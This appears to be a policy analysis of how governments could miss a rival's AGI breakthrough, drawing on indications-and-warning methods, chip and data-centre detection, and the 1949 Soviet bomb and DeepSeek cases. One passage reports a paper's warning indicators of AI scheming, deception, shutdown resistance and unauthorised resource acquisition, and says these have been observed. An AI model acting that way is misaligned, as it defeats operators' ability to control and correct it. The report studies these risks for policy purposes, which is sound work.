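# How governments could miss a rival's breakthrough to artificial general intelligence

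## What a government might fail to notice, and why it would matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and security analysts have begun to ask what would happen if one country succeeded and its rivals did not find out in time. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, an American public policy research organisation, put a version of that question to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people in the field.

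In that scenario the lab at least makes an announcement, which a rival state might not do. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, assumes that other countries would try to keep secret any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage. It adds that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the US defence establishment works on the problem on the scale needed to avoid strategic surprise.

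Strategic surprise here means a development by a rival that changes the balance of power and that a government did not expect, or did not expect so soon. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) add that the surprise must catch a decision-maker responsible for the relevant policy. A development that analysts had foreseen for years can therefore still be a strategic surprise if the president did not expect it. They also require that the event call for a major response, and concede that this makes the label partly discretionary, since leaders choose how strongly to react.

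Intelligence services have long used a method called indications and warning to anticipate threats. Analysts list the signs that would precede a feared event, watch for them, and alert decision-makers when they appear. Signs of a coming land invasion might include fuel depots near the border, field hospitals and cancelled leave. A sign is useful as an indicator only if it is more likely when an invasion is coming than when none is. Troop movements are weak evidence if the army exercises in the same place every spring. Russia relied on that ambiguity in 2022, when it passed off its preparations to attack Ukraine as training.

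### The RAND argument

Mitre drew his testimony from a paper of the same title that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. The five problems are a sudden and decisive new weapon, a broader shift in the balance of national power, non-experts who gain the means to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability among the states and companies racing to be first. Surprise matters most for the decisive weapon and for instability.

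Mitre's example of a decisive weapon is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can be launched. Much of the weapon's usefulness would depend on the victim not knowing about it, because a government with some months' warning could repair its most exposed software, cut critical networks off from the internet and prepare other means of command.

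*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that Mitre and Predd helped to edit, contains conflicting views on where the danger from AGI lies. James Fearon, writing in it, thinks that strategists overstate the worst case. He argues that AGI would not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the task is enormously complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, random movements, isolated networks and other ways of delivering a bomb. Most of these defences take time to put in place, though, so his argument holds for a state that has kept its defences ready, and to that extent it depends on the state having had warning.

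The instability that Mitre describes could arise even if the weapon does not exist. In his account, what governments believe about whether anyone can build AGI, and whether its first owner would gain an advantage, could matter as much as the technology, because a state acts on what it thinks its rival can do. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that fear of a disarming strike may prompt a leader to attack first even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

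A government can overlook a rival's breakthrough (a missed detection) or believe a rival has made one when it hasn't (a false alarm). *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of each. American agencies might fail to notice that a Chinese lab had started using a powerful new model design, and find out too late to respond. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips just for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain), and trigger a campaign of sabotage.

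Several scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, later came to believe that false alarms about German and Soviet progress had pushed them to work with too little caution. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere.

It is less clear whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt that they would here. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. The paper makes an exception if one side can plainly see that the other's AI is in an "intelligence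 explosion", a runaway process of self-improvement. If that is right, accurate warning is itself dangerous, because a government would be more willing to consider an attack if it clearly saw an intelligence explosion than if it only vaguely suspected one. In her chapter of the 2025 volume, Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states assume the worst about what they cannot see. Both positions draw on the Cold War, particularly the Cuban missile crisis, so the evidence does little to settle the question.

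In the video that RAND published with his written testimony, Mitre asks the government to understand the current state of a technology it is not developing itself, to look for military uses, including possible pathways to a wonder weapon, and to prepare for contingencies. One contingency he lists is "technological surprise, and the Chinese get ahead". He wants plans ready for that case but does not say how a government would learn that it had arisen. Neither the video nor the testimony proposes a warning system, and the phrase "indications and warning" does not appear in the testimony.

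### Four ways to miss a breakthrough

A government may not know that a project exists, for example because a rival state trains a large model in a data centre registered as an ordinary commercial site. It may know of the project but misjudge when it will succeed, for example by expecting human-level ability in the mid-2030s when the lab gets there in 2028. It may get the date right but misjudge what the system can do, taking a rival's model for a better office assistant when it can also break into military networks. Or it may receive a warning and fail to act, for example because the report that a rival is months away reaches a president who is preoccupied with a war elsewhere.

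These failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another. For example, better satellite pictures might reveal the data centre, but they would not help a president who has no time to read about it.

Langan Riekhof and Lin play down the risk of hidden projects. They argue that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice of new technology, and that unforeseen uses may be the greater danger. Their main recent case is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model shocked policymakers in Washington in January 2025 but not most AI researchers. They also count misjudging the timing of a breakthrough as a kind of surprise, as happened with the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. Their confidence about early notice seems sound for AI so far, but it depends on laboratories continuing to publish. A laboratory that thought it was close to AGI, or a state backing it, would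 have an obvious reason to stop.

The surprise could also come from an American company. The US government ran the Manhattan Project and so knew about its own bomb, but private companies build today's leading models. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, notes in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that crucial advances in military technology could now happen beyond the government's control, or even its knowledge. An American company might finish a system of human-level ability and use it for its own research for half a year before Washington learned of it from a press release. Mitre's question to the Senate applies to this case as well as the Chinese one, because he spoke only of "a leading AI lab" and didn't specify its nationality.

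### Would there be an event to notice?

The argument so far depends on two assumptions that may be wrong: that AGI would arrive as a distinct event, and that its first owner would gain a lead worth fearing.

Analysts who expect such a lead call it a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their view that sufficiently advanced AI would let its owner produce new weapons and defences, until it could destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses of its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* is a main source for this view, adds that once AI improves AI, a lead of a few months could be the difference between systems of roughly human level and systems substantially above it.

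*Against racing to AGI* (2025) tests this reasoning by numbering the levels of AI capability. A decisive advantage requires some level, N, at which AI can overpower everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1. So either a single step must be enormous, or the leader must be many steps ahead. A long lead is hard to keep because, according to the paper, present cybersecurity cannot prevent a state from stealing the model.

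Mitre's own testimony gives another reason for doubt. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's finding that, in military history, the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than being the first to achieve the breakthrough. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance by building AGI. The owner would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks at a cost that compared well with other ways of doing them, and in some cases turning its abilities into power could prove unworkable.

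If the historical pattern holds, a government that missed the breakthrough would still have years to notice its rival adopting the technology and to catch up. But the pattern comes from technologies like the tank, for which armies had to build factories, train crews and rewrite their doctrine. A program that finds flaws in computer networks needs little of that, and its owner can run thousands of copies on the day it first works. Horowitz's history therefore applies least well to Mitre's cyber weapon. It is a better guide to what AGI would do for ground forces or a whole economy.

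AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment that a government could notice. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. It warns that these phases might blur together, because AGI's emergence could be neither discrete nor observable. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* refers to an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold". A nuclear test scatters radioactive particles that an aircraft can collect on a filter. Rehman expects no equivalent for the first superintelligence, and thinks recognition will come late and gradually. People already disagree about whether AGI exists. Third Way's *What Is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen considered OpenAI's 2025 model o3 to be AGI.

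As of December 2026, public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematics problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Yet the same models still fail at some things people find easy. The leading labs also have stronger, unreleased models.

It is hard to find a single point in that record that separates AGI from what falls short of it. Particular abilities give clearer thresholds, such as whether a system can find unknown flaws in well-defended software faster than the defenders can fix them, or whether it can run a research programme without human help. A government can test the models of its own country's companies for these abilities, then estimate how likely it is that a rival has them too.

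Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders should prepare despite such doubts, because they rarely get to choose what they will have to deal with. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd grant that nobody can know AI's exact path either, and conclude that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they expect much or little from the technology.

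This is a good argument for preparations that cost little if no breakthrough comes, such as stronger networks or officials who can read the technical evidence. It is a much weaker argument for measures such as sabotaging a rival's data centres, which would be disastrous if the alarm were false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and count the all-out race itself as a danger, to the extent that it is driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would prefer the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces a rival fields. A state prepared in that way could safely be wrong about its rival's progress for longer, and would have less reason to act on a doubtful sign.

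## Choosing what to watch

Analysts who set up a warning system first describe the event they fear, precisely enough that two of them would agree on whether it had happened. They then work out what the rival would have to do beforehand. For each step, they choose an indicator that an outsider could observe, and they record how often it occurs in ordinary times. Finally, they decide how much evidence would justify an alert and write that threshold down before the evidence arrives, so that nobody can change it later to suit an opinion.

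*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to a different danger, in which an AI system departs so far from its limits that its operators can no longer stop it or undo what it has done. The paper separates indicators (behaviours that would in theory signal a loss of control) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours). It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, resistance to shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training was not meant to produce, and gradual drift in behaviour.

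The institute's warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in deployed systems, and at level 3, there are several incidents with a consistent pattern. At level 4, there are widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5, the means of control have failed. The institute finds that all seven behaviours have already appeared in both experiments and deployed products, which puts the world at level 2 at least on its scale.

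This scale depends on researchers testing the systems and on users reporting what goes wrong. A government watching a rival's secret project has neither source of evidence, so it has to choose signs it can see from outside.

### A worked example

Suppose a government fears that a Chinese laboratory has built a system able to do AI research without human help, and has kept it secret from everyone outside the Chinese state. Training such a system takes thousands of advanced chips in buildings with a large power supply, and so does running enough copies at once to gain much from it. One possible indicator is therefore a large data centre with no known customers for its computing power.

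Such buildings are more common than they may seem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. This is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone. A large stock of chips does not imply a leading AI laboratory either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the best-funded American labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems.

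With that baseline, one unexplained site is weak evidence. The government might decide that analysts should look more closely at a single site but alert ministers only if independent evidence supports the same conclusion, such as several well-known AI researchers leaving their posts and moving to the same town. The exact rule matters less than having one that analysts can apply without debating it each time.

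A data centre is one of several things to watch. The main groups of indicators differ in what they reveal and in how much notice they give:

| Indicators | What they can reveal | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data centres and power | How large a project could be, and perhaps where it is | A year or more ahead, during construction |
| Researchers and publications | Who is working on what | Months or years ahead |
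| Information from inside a project | What the system can do and what its owners intend | At any stage, if a source exists |
| Released models and test scores | What the rival was able to do some time ago | After the breakthrough |

### Finding chips and data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether the parties to an international agreement could find undeclared AI facilities. Such an agreement might let inspectors read electricity records or fly over a country. Without one, a government can rely only on means that need no cooperation from its rival: satellites, trade and company records, and whatever human sources it has.

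More AI chips can be traced to an owner than to a location. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, gives locations for about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

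The catalogue covers only big sites that public sources reveal, so 15 percent is a poor guide to what an intelligence service could find. Satellites can search more widely, and a data centre is recognisable by its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with this much cooling stands out. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a shipping container.

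The researcher Joshua Clymer got results consistent with this from a program he built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

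A government that had located 99 percent of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China could still be missing 11,200, enough for one site of about 11 megawatts, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably find. This estimate assumes that the chips are counted in H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the compute of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give the size of a facility in H100-equivalents but the world's stock in "chips". If the stock is a count of physical chips, many of them are probably weaker than an H100, and the missing site would be smaller and harder to see.

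All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Concealment raises the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide.

### Why compute may mislead

Whether one missing site matters depends on how much compute a breakthrough takes, and recent evidence suggests that it takes less than most outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in what models can do came mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same ability from less compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.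 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute its models take, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

By a rough calculation, a site with 11,200 H100s could train a model on the scale of most of the year's Claude models in less than nine months, if its owner knew how. A site that size is about the smallest that satellites can find. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The site would then perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 260 days.

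The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching the same ability a year later would take about 1,900 chips over the same 260 days, drawing less than 2 megawatts. Clymer's classifier missed every site of that size. An indicator based on building size therefore becomes less useful each year unless detection improves as fast as the algorithms do.

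Laws that use compute thresholds have the same difficulty. The safety laws in California and New York both define frontier models by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, notes that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold one-tenth as high. A government that set its alert level by training compute would also have to keep revising it.

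Improvements in method are hard to see from outside. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reviews a catalogue of past improvements and finds that researchers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s, which would draw about 8 kilowatts by the ratio above. With its January 2025 model, DeepSeek had already shown how far a company could get with modest compute.

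In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That objection is fair, but a larger one is that the figure describes only the training of a finished model, and a laboratory also uses compute for experiments, generating training data and failed attempts. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

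A state that had to make its own discoveries would need much more than one small site, so satellites would have a better chance of finding its project. A state that had stolen or copied the methods could manage with less. Counting chips can help rule out very large projects, but it cannot show that a rival has no project, and it is a poor measure of how far a known project has progressed.

### What released models and researchers reveal

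A released model gives much firmer evidence of ability because anyone can test it, but that evidence comes late. Kaplan's article included results for three unreleased Anthropic models, dating from August, September and November 2026. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests, its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The unreleased September model scored 181.8 and the November one 186.3, according to 机器之心. So anyone who judged Anthropic in early December by its released models saw a level of ability that the company had passed in September. Even a gap of two or three months would matter if Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI could improve AI.

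OpenAI provides a similar case. In November 2026 it published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders got the data showing this change about nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A rival state would have little reason to reveal that information.

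Test scores have a further weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure, even in public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If evaluators struggle to rank systems they can use freely, a government will find it even harder to infer a rival's best system from an older one.

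Changes in researchers' behavior can give earlier notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Analysts could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing or change employers without explanation. But the lack of papers was a good indicator in 1942 because physicists normally published their results. Commercial AI laboratories keep many of their methods secret to protect their business, so a lack of papers is now much weaker evidence of a military project. It would be stronger evidence if the group had previously published freely.

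### Information from inside

The most direct evidence would come from within the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute among uses. The first measure would be an excellent indicator of the feared event in the worked example because it tracks progress towards research without human help. Outsiders can obtain it only if the company reports it truthfully or someone inside passes it on.

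Even access to a laboratory doesn't settle how quickly it is advancing. Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's how to put it together. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version. A government with one source in a foreign laboratory would see far less than METR did, and a single figure could easily mislead it. In Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against 149 for o3, so a spy who reported only the pretraining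 results would have ranked the two models the wrong way round.

A company might also hide a rapid advance from everyone, including its own government. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, argues that once AI can greatly speed up research, its owner gains more by using the best system internally than by selling it. Publicity would also attract foreign thieves, spur competitors, and perhaps lead the government to slow the work or take it over.

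The essay concludes that a secret advance is somewhat unlikely but plausible. Large projects need many employees, and employees talk. They also need enormous amounts of power, and investors usually want to see a product. But the essay argues that AI systems would do most of the work, so fewer people would have to know. It also argues that the company would have built most of its data centres before the advance began, and that it could keep raising money by selling weaker models.

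The essay assumes that companies rarely hold models much better than those they sell, and discusses why that might change. This premise is now dated, because by November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between two of its public releases that summer. But Anthropic disclosed its internal model's lead voluntarily, and a reader who replied to the essay thought the record so far was evidence against secrecy.

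An employee could raise the alarm, but according to the essay, the public would probably not believe the warning after years of exaggerated claims about AI. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of the system doing research by itself. The essay also suggests that outsiders might notice if a company had far more compute than its customers could be using, a check similar to the indicator in the worked example. To work this out, an analyst would need to know how much compute each public model consumes and how heavily people use it. Companies rarely publish either number, and the data centres that serve customers look the same from above as those that run AI researchers.

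## Judging what the signs mean

On 24 August 1949 the CIA circulated a report that gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Five days later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that US forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate between 1946 and 1948. In the first forecast, in October 1946, the Office of Reports and Estimates, which produced the intelligence agencies' joint judgement on the question, expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts doubted that the Russians could build one before 1953. The CIA's director, Admiral Hillenkoetter (1948), told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was "remotely possible"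 but mid-1953 more likely.

### What Washington knew

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked for the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through scientific papers, but Soviet security soon made that impossible, so they relied on what they could estimate from a distance, especially the supply of uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of it, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the best deposits elsewhere.

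A chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, supplied evidence that pointed the other way. In December 1946 he reported that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use calcium that pure to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could name a non-nuclear use for so much of it. A source at the plant later provided shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium for the Soviets. The CIA tested samples of the calcium, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the production figures.

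The analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and thought it pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. But in June 1947 they decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore for that, and so had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. They added the time the Americans had needed to get from that stage to a bomb, and arrived at January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit".

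The ore figure was wrong. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable uranium in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of it. The American timetable was also a poor guide, because the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked: a published American account of how the bomb was made, German specialists, spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the certainty that a bomb would work. William Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test for the National Security Archive, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. As late as 1950 the CIA believed that they had gained nothing from spying.

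Better evidence in 1949 partly misled the analysts. A State Department note on the joint estimate of 1 July reported definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Washington hadn't picked up even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. Gordon Arneson, who wrote the note, added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor. The forecast kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because of a suspected plutonium extraction plant.

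The Soviets did have a graphite reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, it stood near Chelyabinsk in the Urals and made the plutonium for the first test. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who ran the programme, had told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. In October 1949, CIA analysts worked backwards from the test and concluded in a memo, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)*, that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

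### How Washington found out

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch debris from an atomic explosion. Technicians in Alaska found that the filters were radioactive. This was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

Even this evidence was ambiguous at first. Six days later, Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveillance* (1949) gave Truman four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from America's plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. A volcano in northern Japan had been active on 2 September. Over the next two weeks, American and British planes collected more air, the US Navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington, and separate laboratories examined the debris. They concluded that the Soviets had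 exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

The system had been operating routinely only since that spring, but it worked well. It could detect a bomb only after it exploded, so it gave no advance notice. Its findings also did not reach everyone who needed them. Burr reports that on 20 September, three days before Truman spoke, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Burr blames analysts who had lost touch with scientific intelligence. Secrecy may have contributed, since Hillenkoetter had restricted his report of 9 September to very few readers.

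Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months, but he was counting from mid-1950, the date he had earlier called remotely possible. The estimate was wrong by almost four years if measured from the date he had called most probable.

Historians disagree about where the fault lay. Steury, like the CIA's own head of scientific intelligence at the time, mostly blames analysis, since the agency had the calcium reports and set them aside. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, thinks the Americans failed at collecting information, interpreting it and getting it to policymakers. He points out that they broke up an effective atomic intelligence organisation after the war and scattered its staff among several agencies. That helps explain why they missed the ore in the Urals and the graphite reactor. But the calcium reports were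 timely, detailed and well corroborated, so on that point Steury is more convincing.

### The German bomb scare

The organisation that the Americans broke up had grown out of the opposite error, overestimating a rival. During the Second World War, Allied scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Quinn's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (2014) records that leading physicists warned President Roosevelt that Germany was perhaps two years ahead. Yet *The Race for the Bomb*, by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and that they never built a large industrial programme.

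The Allies learned this from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies and seized laboratories, papers and people. At Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found documents showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind in reactor research. Yet the overestimate persisted. In 2005 Steury still described the physicist Werner Heisenberg as having been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

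Houghton suggests that the two errors had a common cause. American leaders thought very highly of German science and poorly of Soviet science, and in each case they relied on their general opinion of a country's scientists instead of evidence about its bomb program. The Alsos team could correct the first error because the Allied advance gave it access to German sites. American investigators had no such access to Elektrostal, and a government trying to assess a rival's AI laboratory in peacetime has the same difficulty.

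### Signals, noise and the limits of reform

In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the United States was unprepared for the Japanese attack of 1941 even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes. She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to the coming event, from noise, the evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. In 1941 the noise included signs that Japan would strike south or into Siberia. The signals look obvious today because everyone knows the attack followed.

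In 1947 analysts also had to weigh the calcium evidence against the ore surveys, a belief that export controls were depriving the Soviets of equipment, and news that made the programme look slow. Hillenkoetter's 1948 memo mentioned that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. That report may well have been true, but it pointed to the wrong date for the first Soviet bomb.

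In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling warned of a "poverty of expectations", a fixation on familiar dangers rather than likely ones. The Office of Reports and Estimates produced roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and by Steury's count none was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections.

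But noise doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the analysts had picked out the calcium as a signal, worked out what it implied and then rejected that conclusion. The political scientist Richard Betts gives a better explanation in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argues that reorganising the agencies cannot prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers, and reforms decay. He also argues that the cure for one mistake often causes another. Before the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, for example, officials disregarded warning signs that contradicted finished assessments. In Cyprus a year later, they relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis.

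Worst-case analysis is one of the remedies Betts doubts. If the Americans had assumed the worst in 1947, they would have believed the calcium evidence and forecast an earlier Soviet bomb. But they had assumed the worst about Germany and were wrong for two years. Betts also argues that leaders who dismiss correct warnings cause more of the major failures than analysts who miss the evidence do. The Soviet case fits this argument less well, since Truman received no correct warning to dismiss.

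### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek gave much more public notice than the Soviet bomb makers did. The company released its first coding model in November 2023. In February 2024 it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced a less computationally demanding form of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It later used this method for R1. Its V2 model of May 2024 was so cheap to run that it started a price war among Chinese AI companies. On 20 November it previewed a reasoning model, about ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model.

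The V3 model followed on 26 December. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. A cluster of that size draws roughly 2 megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out reliably. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it.

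Investors took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. This was then the largest one-day loss for any American company. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The news outlet The Information reported that Meta had set up several teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

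Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic surprise as surprising the responsible decision-maker. By that definition, Trump's reaction to DeepSeek suggests that whatever warning American intelligence agencies gave was inadequate. But Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said in March 2025 that White House officials had been watching the company since about November 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 model was about where one would expect, given how fast costs were falling, and that people should have noticed it a month earlier.

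Both men had a reason to play R1 down. Buchanan had worked on the export controls that it seemed to discredit, and Amodei supported those controls and ran a competitor. But the publication dates are independent evidence for the view that R1 followed a visible trend. Anyone who read DeepSeek's papers in December could have expected something like it, but most investors and politicians hadn't read them. DeepSeek also happened to release R1 on the day that Trump took office, when many of the officials who had been following the company were leaving their jobs.

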